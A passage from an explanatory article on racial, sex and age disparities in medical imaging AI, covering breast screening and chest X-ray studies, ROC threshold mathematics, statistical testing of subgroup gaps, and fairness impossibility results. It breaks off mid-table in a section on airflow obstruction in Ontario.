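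A second team, at Harvard Medical School, later tested four pathology models on 20 types of cancer. Caruso reports in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* that performance differed between groups by race, sex or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. The models had more difficulty with lung cancer subtypes in African American patients and in men, and with breast cancer subtypes in younger patients. The team's correction, FAIR-Path, trains a model to emphasise differences between cancer types and play down those between demographic groups. It reduced the disparities by about 88%, a much larger effect than Vaidya and colleagues got from standard corrections. The team next plans to study how biased pathology models are in places with different patients and laboratory practices.

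Black patients are not always the group with the worst results. *Ancestry associated performance variability* examines models that predict mutations in EGFR, a gene that guides the choice of lung cancer drugs. In a cohort of 1,759 patients, the better model had an AUROC of 0.84 for European ancestry, 0.85 for African ancestry and 0.68 for Asian ancestry. The cohort included only 54 patients of African ancestry and 95 of Asian ancestry, but the confidence intervals for the Asian and European groups do not overlap. The AUROC differed by a similar amount between sample types, at 0.86 for lung tissue and 0.66 for samples from the pleura, the lining around the lung.

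### Retinal images

Evidence on retinal images is sparser and mixed. *AI Progress in Skin Lesion Analysis* (2020) mentions its authors' earlier work, in which retinal models did worse in people with darker skin, and models developed mostly on White patients did worse in Asian patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, that found both underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis in under-served groups. By contrast, Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant racial difference in AUROC for glaucoma.

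Some differences in accuracy are between places rather than patient groups. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had a sensitivity of 87% in validation. In public clinics in northern India, its sensitivity was 60% to 80% and its specificity was as low as 14%, partly because the cameras there produced poorer images. This result gives little evidence about whether the model works better for some patients than for others in the same clinic.

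### Breast screening

In the British breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram. An arbitration panel decides if they disagree and, at some centres, whenever either reader wants to recall the woman for more tests. Two studies from March 2026 used past mammograms to test whether a Google system could serve as one of the readers: *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues) and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues).

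| | Kelly and colleagues | Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Screening centres | 5 | 2 |
| Women analysed | 115,973 | 45,602 |
| Women with cancer | 2,001 | 723 |
| Comparison | AI alone against the first human reader | Human plus AI against two humans, after arbitration |
| Sensitivity, with AI | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| Sensitivity, humans only | 43.7% | 48.0% |
| False positive rate, with AI | 5.7% | 3.2% |
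| False positive rate, humans only | 4.8% | 3.5% |

The sensitivities look low because both studies counted cancers found up to 39 months after the mammogram, many of which no reader could have been expected to see.

Neither team found notable differences between AI and human reading in the subgroups they examined, which included age, ethnicity, local deprivation and breast density. Kelly and colleagues tested whether the AI's sensitivity was no more than 5 percentage points below the first reader's, and could not rule out a larger shortfall in two subgroups. In one of the ten bands of local deprivation, the AI's sensitivity was 7.0 points higher, but the confidence interval ran from 10.3 points lower to 24.4 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points lower. At the overall cancer rate, these groups of 2,192 and 1,132 women would contain only about 38 and 20 cancers.

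Small numbers are a greater problem in the other study, by Warren and colleagues, where 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Sensitivity was lower with AI than without it by 5.7 percentage points for women whose mammograms came from Siemens machines (35 cases) and by 6.0 points for those with no recorded ethnicity (83 cases). Both confidence intervals include zero. Black women made up 9% of those screened, and the same share of the 723 cases would be about 65. With 65 cases, a sensitivity of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI*, caution against treating a non-significant result in such a small group as evidence of safety.

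The studies do not independently confirm each other because they share many authors, the same AI system and, almost certainly, many of the same women. One centre in each study has exactly 169 cancers found at screening, 68 that appeared between screenings and 112 found at the next round.

Comparing the AI with human readers within each subgroup does not measure the gap between subgroups. Suppose that both find 60% of cancers in one group of women and 40% in another. The AI matches the human readers in each group, but it misses 40% of cancers in the first group and 60% in the second. A screening service can use the British results to judge whether AI would leave some women worse off than they are now, but not to establish that the AI is equally sensitive in every ethnic group.

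In one comparison like those in the chest X-ray studies, Kelly and colleagues checked whether the AI's scores matched the actual frequency of cancer in each group. The AI somewhat overestimated the risk for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59, which would tend to cause unnecessary recalls, but the overestimation was clearest at thresholds outside the range the study used. A change of equipment had a more visible effect, with the AI recalling 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the older model.

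For mammography at Emory University in Atlanta, Yala and colleagues reported a gap of 0.061 between racial groups. Lotfinia and colleagues compared this gap with the differences expected by chance and found that it was not statistically significant.

### Research models and products in use

Most of these results come from research models. Google's breast screening system is closer to a product, and Kelly and colleagues ran it on new mammograms at 12 London sites without letting it influence care. The system initially recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, so the team had to raise the system's thresholds. The 9,266 mammograms included 73 cancers, far too few to compare sensitivity between ethnic groups.

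In clinical use, the error rate for patients can differ from the model's own error rate because people can overrule the model. Warren and colleagues found that human readers at arbitration overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged. People may also correct a model's mistakes more often in some patient groups than in others, which the model's error rate does not measure.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tests several publicly available phone apps for skin lesions on 102 of the Stanford photographs, too few to give a reliable error rate for each skin type. Developers disclosed the demographic make-up of the training data for fewer than 30% of authorised devices in a decade-long review, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

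In their systematic review, Ojukwu and colleagues set out to gather the US evidence by race and ethnicity. They included 27 studies but do not say how many report sensitivity and specificity by race. Their summary table describes only three that clearly tested an imaging model across racial or under-served groups, on chest X-rays, glaucoma and breast ultrasound. A fourth, on COVID-19, found differences between subgroups that the table doesn't identify. Many of the others cover different subjects, such as sepsis prediction or waiting times in children's emergency care, although the review's criteria exclude non-imaging AI and studies of children alone.

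Ojukwu and colleagues conclude that several studies found lower sensitivity or more underdiagnosis in minority patients, particularly Black and Hispanic patients. Some of the citations for this are weak. One is a comparison of AI with clinicians, and another is a study titled *Validating racial and ethnic non-bias of artificial intelligence decision support*, which suggests the opposite result. Ojukwu and colleagues could not do a meta-analysis because the studies used different methods and many lacked detailed figures for each group.

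## How one threshold gives groups different error rates

A chest X-ray model can rank patients equally well within each of two groups and still have different error rates in them at a shared threshold. A standard statistical model of test scores shows how this happens. It can also be used to check roughly whether higher or lower scores in one group are enough to explain a measured difference in error rates.

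### Shifted scores

Suppose that the scores of images without the finding follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the scores of images with the finding follow a second bell curve of the same width, centred further up the scale. According to *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, this is perhaps the most common model of the ROC curve. The unit is the standard deviation of either bell curve, and zero is the average score without the finding. Let d be the average score with the finding, t the threshold, and Φ(x) the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then

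FPR = 1 − Φ(t)

sensitivity = Φ(d − t)

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

The first two formulas give the share of each bell curve above the threshold. The third comes from comparing the scores of two random images, one with the finding and one without. The difference between their scores averages d, and its standard deviation is √2 because the two variances of 1 add. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so it depends on d but not on t.

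A real network's scores lie between 0 and 1 and rarely form bell curves, but the formulas still apply if stretching the scale can make both sets of scores roughly normal. Stretching doesn't change any calls as long as the images stay in the same order and the threshold moves with them.

With d = 1.5, the AUROC is Φ(1.06), or 0.86. A false positive rate of 0.20 requires t = 0.84, and sensitivity is then Φ(0.66), or 0.74. If every score in a second group is 0.2 lower, the shared threshold is in effect 0.2 higher for these patients, at 1.04. Their false positive rate is 0.15 and their sensitivity is 0.68. The distance d is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.86.

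These formulas closely fit the effusion results from CheXpert. Glocker and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 in both White and Black patients, which corresponds to d = 1.53. The false positive rates of 21% for White and 16% for Black patients imply effective thresholds of 0.81 and 0.99, so the scores of Black patients would be 0.19 standard deviations lower. The formulas then give sensitivities of 76% and 70%, compared with measured values of 77% and 71%. A small difference in ranking may also contribute. When the team resampled the test set so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the AUROC was 0.87 for White and 0.85 for Black patients. They concluded that the model was worse at detecting effusions in Black patients.

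The formulas also explain why Youden's J hardly differed between the groups. J is highest when the threshold is halfway between the two averages, at t = d/2, and near that point a small shift in scores changes sensitivity and the false positive rate by almost the same amount. At a stricter threshold, sensitivity changes more. If d is 1.5 and the false positive rate is 5.0%, sensitivity is 44.2%. Lowering every score by 0.2 reduces the false positive rate to 3.3% and sensitivity to 36.5%, so J drops from 0.39 to 0.33 although the model ranks the images as well as before. A lower J in one group is therefore weak evidence of poorer ranking, especially at thresholds chosen to keep false positives rare.

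### Poorer ranking

A group can also have different error rates because the model is worse at distinguishing that group's sick patients from its healthy ones, which corresponds to a smaller d in the formulas. In the last column of the table, scores are 0.25 higher than in the reference group for images without the finding and 0.25 lower for images with it.

| | Reference group | All scores 0.2 lower | Poorer ranking |
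|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without the finding | 0 | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| Average score with the finding | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| d | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 74% | 68% | 66% |

The last two groups have different problems, which sensitivity alone doesn't reveal because the model misses about a third of the disease in both. Their false positive rates differ, and so do the remedies. Lowering the threshold by 0.2 would give the group with shifted scores the same error rates as the reference group, but no threshold can do this for the group with poorer ranking. At a false positive rate of 20%, that group's sensitivity is only 56%, and reaching 74% would mean accepting a false positive rate of 37%.

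A group can have both shifted scores and poorer separation between patients with and without the disease. On dark skin, the skin cancer model DeepDerm had fewer false alarms and far lower sensitivity than on light skin, which suggests that its scores were lower. Its AUROC was also lower, meaning that it separated malignant from benign lesions less well.

Equal AUROCs do not guarantee that a new threshold will make the error rates equal, because curves of different shapes can have the same area under them. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the general formula for bell curves of unequal width, which replaces d with the distance between the two averages and √2 with the square root of the sum of the two variances. If the disease in one group ranges from barely visible to obvious, the scores of sick patients might spread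 twice as widely around an average of 2.37. The AUROC would again be 0.86, but at a false positive rate of 5%, sensitivity would be 64% in this group and 44% in the reference group. Comparing whole curves is therefore safer than comparing areas.

### Patients from different groups in one queue

A group's AUROC measures only how well the model ranks that group's sick patients above its own healthy patients. But a hospital that uses the scores to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first ranks patients from all groups together. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns that comparing AUROCs between groups can mislead for this reason.

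*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposed a measure for this case, the cross-group AUROC or xAUC. It is the probability that a random sick patient from one group scores higher than a random healthy patient from another. In the example above, a sick patient from the reference group outranks a healthy one from the shifted group 89% of the time, but a sick patient from the shifted group outranks a healthy one from the reference group only 82% of the time. The AUROC within each group is 0.86, so it does not show this difference.

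Kallus and Zhou found such a case in data from the Framingham Heart Study. A simple model that predicted heart disease over ten years had an AUROC of 0.768 in both women and men. Men who developed the disease scored higher than women who did not in 80% of pairs, while women who developed it scored higher than men who did not in 74%. The data were patient records rather than images, but the calculation is the same for any score. So a shift in scores between groups can put some sick patients further back in the queue even when nobody sets a threshold.

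### Selective underdiagnosis or a different operating point

The dispute over the 2021 chest X-ray study concerns this pattern. Groups with more underdiagnosis mostly had less overdiagnosis, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues ruled out random noise and wrote that the result was consistent only with selective underdiagnosis. Yang and colleagues also found this inverse relationship on datasets other than MIMIC-CXR.

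Glocker and colleagues interpreted the pattern differently. The ROC curves of the racial groups had similar shapes, and the shared threshold gave each group a different operating point (a pair of sensitivity and false positive rate) on its curve.

In *meval*, a paper that introduces software for comparing patient groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) repeated the analysis on MIMIC-CXR with one X-ray per patient. They trained a DenseNet-121 and tested it on 1,757 X-rays, chosen to include about 35 positive examples of each label from each of the five largest racial groups. Specificity for "no finding" differed significantly between the groups, but AUROC did not. The ROC curves for White and Black patients were similar, but the same threshold gave a different operating point on each. With so few test images, a moderate difference in AUROC could have gone unnoticed.

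If one group's "no finding" scores are 0.2 higher, with d = 1.5 and the same threshold as before, its underdiagnosis rises from 20% to 26% and its overdiagnosis falls from 26% to 20%. On MIMIC-CXR, Glocker and colleagues measured similar rates, with 19% underdiagnosis and 25% overdiagnosis in White patients, and 25% underdiagnosis and 20% overdiagnosis in Black patients. A shift in the scores therefore produces the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues called selective. They were right that noise alone can't explain it, and Glocker and colleagues were right that the model can still rank both groups equally well.

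Researchers disagree about the cause. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that the models amplify doctors' tendency to overlook illness in these groups. This could explain a difference in operating point, because a model trained on reports that overlook disease in one group would learn to give that group higher "no finding" scores. But the differences between patients that Bernhardt and colleagues pointed to, or differences in how the images were taken, could explain it equally well. The direction of the errors is therefore not enough to tell which explanation is right.

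An experiment by Glocker and colleagues bears on the cause. They tested each model on the other hospital's images, since the training data from Boston and Stanford differ widely in their patients and in how common disease is. On the Boston images, the Stanford-trained model matched the Boston-trained model's false positive rates for "no finding" in both White and Black patients. On the Stanford images, both models had rates of 20% in White patients and 23% in Black patients. The team took this as a sign that the differences between groups may come from the make-up of the test sets rather than from bias in the models. The results make a bias specific to one hospital's training data unlikely, but the two datasets could still share a bias, since doctors at two American teaching hospitals may overlook the same things and both datasets use the same kind of labelling software.

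*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of rare findings on chest X-rays, gives a practical reason to report operating points as well as AUROCs. One method it tested lowered the share of missed cases in the worst-off group without changing any measure of ranking, so AUROCs alone would have shown no improvement.

### Differences expected by chance

Many studies measure the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest values. This gap can't be negative, so it will usually be above zero by chance even if the model works equally well for everyone. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in each of four groups and is tested on 100 sick patients from each. The highest and lowest measured sensitivities will differ by about 8 percentage points on average. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) developed a corrected estimate of how much performance varies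 between groups. On a real dataset, differences that were statistically significant under the uncorrected measures were no longer significant after the correction.

Lotfinia and colleagues resampled patients to estimate how large a difference between groups chance alone would produce. They drew patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they had as many as in the original, and did this 1,000 times. Each time they drew a patient, they included all of that patient's images. They then subtracted each group's value in the full test set from its value in the sample, which removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only random variation. The gap between the largest and smallest remainders is the difference that chance alone produces in that sample. If very few of the 1,000 gaps are as large as the measured one, the measured difference is unlikely to be due to chance.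 Because the team tested many models, they also corrected for the number of tests.

The study drew patients rather than images because the model tends to make the same mistake on X-rays of the same person. A patient with an old scar that resembles pneumonia may cause a false alarm at every visit. If 100 patients have four X-rays each and the model always makes the same call for all four, the 400 images contain no more information than 100 would. For a false positive rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, but treating the images as independent gives 2. The study's MIMIC-CXR test set had 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, or about four each.

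To see how much this matters, the team shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A sound test should then give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

| Measure | Resampling patients | Counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 7% | 21% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 52% |

When the test counted images, about half of the purely random differences in false positive rate looked significant. The effect is probably strongest for this rate because most images lack any given finding, so one patient can contribute many images without it.

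This is a reason to recheck older results, but the data for a full recheck are rarely public. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore used the published group sizes and increased the differences expected by chance to allow for repeated images. After this adjustment, four of eight racial differences in the error rates reported by Glocker and colleagues remained significant, including those in the false positive rate for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR and the sensitivity for effusion on CheXpert. The difference in false positive rate for effusion on CheXpert was no longer significant. The underdiagnosis gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured between groups defined by both race and sex was 12 percentage points, still larger than the 4 or so expected by chance.

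### Ranking and error rates in 133 models

Glocker and colleagues had examined a few networks and one or two labels, as had Sutariya and Petersen. To test whether the pattern was general, Lotfinia and colleagues compared 133 models built on 13 public encoders, using 702,206 images from ten datasets. An encoder is a network, trained in advance, that turns an image into a list of features. The team left the encoders unchanged and, for each finding, trained a simple classifier on the features. Of the models, 117 were for chest X-rays, eight for skin cancer and eight for glaucoma. Each used one threshold for all patients, set so that the model detected 80% of the positive images in the validation data.

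The table gives the differences between racial groups for the 117 chest X-ray models, tested in each hospital separately. The "approximate size needed" is the smallest gap that would give a p-value below 0.05 before correcting for multiple tests.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | | |
| Models with a significant difference | 0 | 0 |
| Median difference | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
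| Approximate size needed | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| **False positive rate** | | |
| Models with a significant difference | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Median expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |

When the team compared patients from the same hospital and age band whose X-rays were taken with the beam in the same direction, false positive rates still differed significantly by race in 88 of the 117 models. Differences in age or beam direction therefore do not fully account for the gap.

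If shifted scores are the explanation, sensitivity should also differ between groups, but no racial difference in sensitivity was significant in either hospital. A likely reason is that sensitivity is measured only on images that have a given finding, and far fewer images have it than lack it. The groups' rankings on false positives and sensitivity are more informative. In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the fewest false positives also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected if the rankings were unrelated. In CheXpert this happened in 48 models, compared with 39 expected, so the evidence for a shift is weaker there.

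The clearest example comes from the youngest patients in MIMIC-CXR, those under 40. The models' median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, and their median sensitivity was 50% and 70%, respectively. The formulas above give d = 1.13 for Hispanic patients and d = 1.11 for White patients, so the models ranked patients almost equally well in both groups, with a shift of about half a standard deviation between the groups. This calculation is rough because the medians combine 13 different findings.

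When test patients from both hospitals were pooled, the racial difference in AUROC was significant in 40 of the 117 models, but in none when each hospital was analyzed separately. The pooled difference in false positive rate was significant in all 117, with a median of 21 percentage points. The groups were unevenly divided between the hospitals. For example, all 552 Hispanic patients came from Boston, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford. Comparing these two groups therefore largely means comparing the two hospitals, and Lotfinia and colleagues recommend reporting each hospital separately.

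Age is an exception to the general pattern. Within hospitals, the AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, and the false positive rate in 116. The models are thus often worse at telling sick from healthy in some age groups, and changing the threshold can't fix that. The AUROC also differed significantly by insurance in 59 models, but patients on Medicare are much older than the others, and none of these differences remained significant when the team compared patients of similar age.

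The AUROC differed significantly between men and women in only one of five datasets, PadChest, where it differed in eight of 54 models. Seven of those eight models detected an enlarged heart, and they ranked women slightly more accurately than men. False positive rates differed by sex much more often, in 93 of the 117 models in MIMIC-CXR and 55 in CheXpert, but in none of the 54 models in the NIH data.

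### Changing the encoder

The team also tested whether the encoder's training was responsible. They trained 22 more encoders on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, starting from networks already trained on general images. Some learned from the X-rays alone, some from disease labels and some from the radiologists' reports. For one set, the team used 5,576 X-rays from each of five racial categories, so that no category dominated. Other encoders learned from reports with words for race, sex and age removed. A final encoder had random settings and no training.

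Together these gave 299 more models, and again no racial difference in AUROC was significant in either hospital. The differences in false positive rate barely changed. Averaged over the two hospitals, the median difference was 8.9 percentage points for encoders trained on the natural mix of patients, 9.6 for those trained on the balanced mix, and 9.3 for the untrained encoder.

The result for the untrained encoder is the most useful, because that network can't have learned anything about race or disease. The gap can therefore appear without any encoder training. But every model also had a classifier on top, which the team trained on the ordinary, unbalanced images and their labels, so bias from the labels or the mix of patients could still have entered at that step. The experiment shows that balancing the encoder's training data does not remove the gap, but the team did not test what would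 happen if the classifier's data were balanced too.

### Ranking differences that the tests could miss

The models may rank patients less accurately in some racial groups even though the differences in AUROC were not significant. In MIMIC-CXR, the median difference of 0.060 was larger than chance would produce on average, but smaller than the 0.082 needed for significance. A gap of that size would matter if it were real, because according to the formulas, a drop in AUROC from 0.86 to 0.80 lowers sensitivity from 75% to 64% at a false positive rate of 20%.

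Lotfinia and colleagues measured how often their test would detect such a gap. They shuffled the race labels among patients, then added random noise to the scores of the smallest group, which makes the ranking worse in that group alone. The test gave a p-value below 0.05 only 25% of the time when the noise produced a median AUROC difference of 0.042, and 64% of the time when the difference was 0.078. The test would therefore often miss moderate differences in ranking in any single model. Combining results from 117 models adds less evidence than 117 independent tests would, because the models were all tested on the same patients.

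Results for the larger groups in the study by Glocker and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. On MIMIC-CXR, their model's AUROC for "no finding" differed by only 0.01 between White, Black and Asian patients. In CheXpert, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median difference that was almost exactly what chance would produce.

The evidence is thinner for other kinds of image. Lotfinia and colleagues applied a simpler version of their test to nine published studies, including several outside chest radiology. Of 34 differences in AUROC, one was significant under the usual estimate of uncertainty and none under a more cautious one. By contrast, 36 of 49 differences in sensitivity or false positive rate were significant. But 20 of the 34 AUROC differences came from a single study of pancreatic cancer on CT scans. The cautious version of the test also often misses real differences when groups are small.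 In simulations where one group's AUROC really was 0.10 lower, it typically detected the difference only 37% of the time.

The AUROC gaps of 0.09 to 0.15 between light and dark skin that Daneshjou and colleagues reported were not statistically significant in the re-test, though chance would produce a gap of only about 0.05 on average. The photographs include only 48 or 49 cancers in each group, too few to tell whether the skin cancer models rank lesions on dark skin less well or mainly give them lower scores.

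All 432 models that Lotfinia and colleagues built use frozen features and a simple classifier. Developers often adjust the whole network for the disease they want to detect, and they choose thresholds to suit a clinical purpose rather than to reach a sensitivity of 80%. The earlier studies trained whole DenseNet-121 networks, which showed the same pattern for race, but only for a few labels. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether separate thresholds for each group would remove the differences in practice.

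## Differences in how common the disease is

In MIMIC-CXR, a pleural effusion is recorded for 27% of White patients' X-rays and 16% of Black patients' X-rays. The model that Glocker and colleagues trained on this dataset has both a lower sensitivity and a lower false positive rate for effusion in Black patients. The difference in prevalence alone doesn't explain these lower rates, because neither rate is calculated using prevalence. The invented groups A and B had the same error rates even though the disease was four times as common in A.

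Those two groups differed only by prevalence shift. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* shows that even then, equal error rates are guaranteed only if the model doesn't use the patient's group. A model might use the group because, for instance, developers enter race or age alongside the image. The best possible model would use it, since it helps predict who is ill.

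Chest X-ray models usually receive only the image, but the image can give the group away through features unrelated to the disease. A network can tell White from non-White patients in MIMIC-CXR with an AUROC of 0.95, according to *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. Strictly speaking, the images then differ between the groups even if the effusions look alike. Both papers use the same formula to show what follows:

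P(disease | image) = sum over groups of P(disease | image, group) × P(group | image)

If the image contains no information about the group, the weights P(group | image) are the same for every patient, so every prediction mixes the groups' risks in the same proportions. If the image identifies the group almost with certainty, one weight is close to 1, and the best model can apply a separate rule to each group, as if the group were one of its inputs.

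### A base rate learned as a prior

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It works most simply with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

log-odds of disease = log-odds of the group's prevalence + log of the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such an image is among patients with the disease than among those without it. If effusions look alike in both groups, this term is the same for equally suspicious X-rays from either group. The first term, the prior, is −0.99 for White patients, whose prevalence is 27%, and −1.66 for Black patients, whose prevalence is 16%. A model that has fully learned these base rates therefore scores a Black patient's X-ray 0.66 lower than an equally suspicious X-ray of a White patient. For example, if the White patient's risk is 50%, the Black patient's is 34%.

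The bell-curve formulas from the previous section convert this gap into error rates. When both curves have the same width, log-odds rise by d for every standard deviation of the score. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81, so the log-odds gap of 0.66 equals about 0.37 standard deviations of the score.

| | White patients | Black patients, no group prior | Black patients, group prior |
|---|---|---|---|
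| Prevalence | 27% | 16% | 16% |
| Effective threshold | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.21 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 83% | 73% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 44% | 55% |

The AUROC is 0.90 in every column. For every 1,000 X-rays of Black patients, the learned prior prevents about 73 false alarms but causes the model to miss about 17 more effusions.

This is an illustration, since it assumes that the model recognises race perfectly, uses the base rates in full and produces bell-shaped scores. Glocker and colleagues measured a smaller shift. The false positive rate was 22% for White patients and 15% for Black patients, and sensitivity was 84% for White patients and 79% for Black patients. If the model had used the base rates in full, and the false positive rate for White patients had still been 22%, Black patients would have had a false positive rate of 13% and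 a sensitivity of 75%.

The prior has the opposite effect for "no finding". This label applies to 40% of Black patients' training images and 29% of White patients', so a model that has learned this difference is more likely to classify a Black patient as healthy. Given an underdiagnosis rate of 19% in White patients, a model that fully applied the prior would have a rate of 29% in Black patients, but the measured rate was 25%.

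So a learned base rate could account for the gaps within one hospital, but it explains them less well when a model is used at another. Effusion is more common at Stanford and differs less between the groups, appearing in 41% of White patients' images and 33% of Black patients' images, a log-odds gap of 0.34. If models kept the base rates they learned in training, the Boston model should show a large gap at Stanford and the Stanford model a small one in Boston. The fourth column of the table gives the rate the formulas predict on that assumption.

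| Trained on | Tested on | FPR, White | FPR, Black, predicted | FPR, Black, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 21% | 15% | 16% |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 22% | 17% | 14% |

The predictions are close in the first two rows and wrong in the last two. A model might recognise race less reliably in another hospital's images, which would explain why the Boston model's gap shrank at Stanford, but not why the Stanford model's gap in Boston was larger than its training data could account for. Something else about the Boston patients or their images must lower Black patients' scores, and part of the gap did remain when the team resampled the test set to equalise age and prevalence.

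Another result suggests that the prior still has some effect. Glocker and colleagues trained a second network on MIMIC-CXR to predict race and sex as well as disease, so it had to represent race. Its AUROCs were the same as before, but its false positive rates for effusion were 23% for White patients and 11% for Black patients, and its sensitivities were 86% and 74%. That gap is wider than the original model's and wider than the full prior would produce. On CheXpert, though, the same change in training barely affected the error rates.

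### One threshold on accurate risks

Learning each group's base rate makes a model's scores more accurate as probabilities. A model is calibrated within groups if its scores match the actual risk in each group, so that, for example, a quarter of the patients given a risk of 25% have the disease. In the worked example, the model flags White patients whose risk is at least 25%. If it uses each group's base rate, it flags Black patients from the same risk. Otherwise, it would flag Black patients from a risk of about 14%, although nobody had chosen to treat them differently.

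A calibrated model with one threshold can have different error rates in different groups even if it has no information about group membership. Suppose X-rays come in two kinds, "suspicious" ones with a 60% risk of disease and "clear" ones with a 10% risk, whoever the patient is. The model classifies the suspicious ones as positive.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious X-rays | 400 | 200 |
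| – with the disease | 240 | 120 |
| Clear X-rays | 600 | 800 |
| – with the disease | 60 | 80 |
| Prevalence | 30% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

A given score corresponds to the same probability of disease in both groups, but the model misses 40% of the disease cases in group B and 20% in group A. The groups here differ in more than prevalence, because 80% of sick patients in group A have a suspicious X-ray, compared with 60% in group B. A shared threshold treats patients with the same risk the same way, but it can't give sick patients in both groups the same chance of detection when more of them look low-risk in one group.

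### Why the rates cannot all be equal

No cleverer model could escape this conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the following equation, which rearranges the formula for positive predictive value:

FPR = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If a model has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity in two groups, but the disease is more common in one of them, its false positive rate must be higher in that group. With a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 80%, the false positive rate must be about 20% at a prevalence of 27% and about 10% at a prevalence of 16%. The exception is a model with no false positives, which has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. If such a model must also have the same negative predictive value in both groups, it can't miss any cases of disease either, so it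 has to be perfect.

Chouldechova studied software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The software's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants in the data reoffended, equally reliable ratings made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

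Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that needs no threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of people with the disease is the same in both groups, and the average score of people without it is also the same in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the disease is equally common in both groups.

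If a model is calibrated for a group, the group's average score equals its disease prevalence, p. Suppose sick patients have the same average score, s, in both groups, and healthy patients have the same average score, h, in both groups. Then p = p × s + (1 − p) × h, which gives p / (1 − p) = h / (1 − s). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their prevalence must also be the same, unless prediction is perfect (h = 0 and s = 1).

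Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the disease is nearly equally common in the groups. The theorem covers any way of assigning risk scores, so it applies to a panel of radiologists as well as to a neural network. Kleinberg and colleagues give medical tests for diseases that are much more common in some groups than in others as one example of where the question of meeting all three conditions arises.

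Chouldechova points out that calibration doesn't guarantee equal predictive values at a threshold. In the effusion example, the calibrated model's positive predictions are correct 61% of the time for White patients and 55% of the time for Black patients. The threshold is 25% for both groups, but a larger share of the White patients above it have predicted risks far above 25%.

### Airflow obstruction in Ontario

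*Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example with large differences in prevalence between patient groups. The researchers trained a network to estimate from a chest X-ray how much of a full breath a patient can blow out in the first second. A share below 0.70 counts as airflow obstruction, the main criterion for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The data came from 3,537 adults at a hospital network in Mississauga who had an X-ray and a breathing test within 30 days of each other. The study complements work on public datasets because the breathing test, rather than a radiologist's report, determines who has the disease.

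The test set held 3,273 examinations of 708 patients, about half of them with obstruction. Overall sensitivity was 70% and the false positive rate was 28%. The hospital had no record of ethnicity, so the team inferred it from surnames.

| | Examinations | Prevalence | Sensitivity | FPR | PPV |
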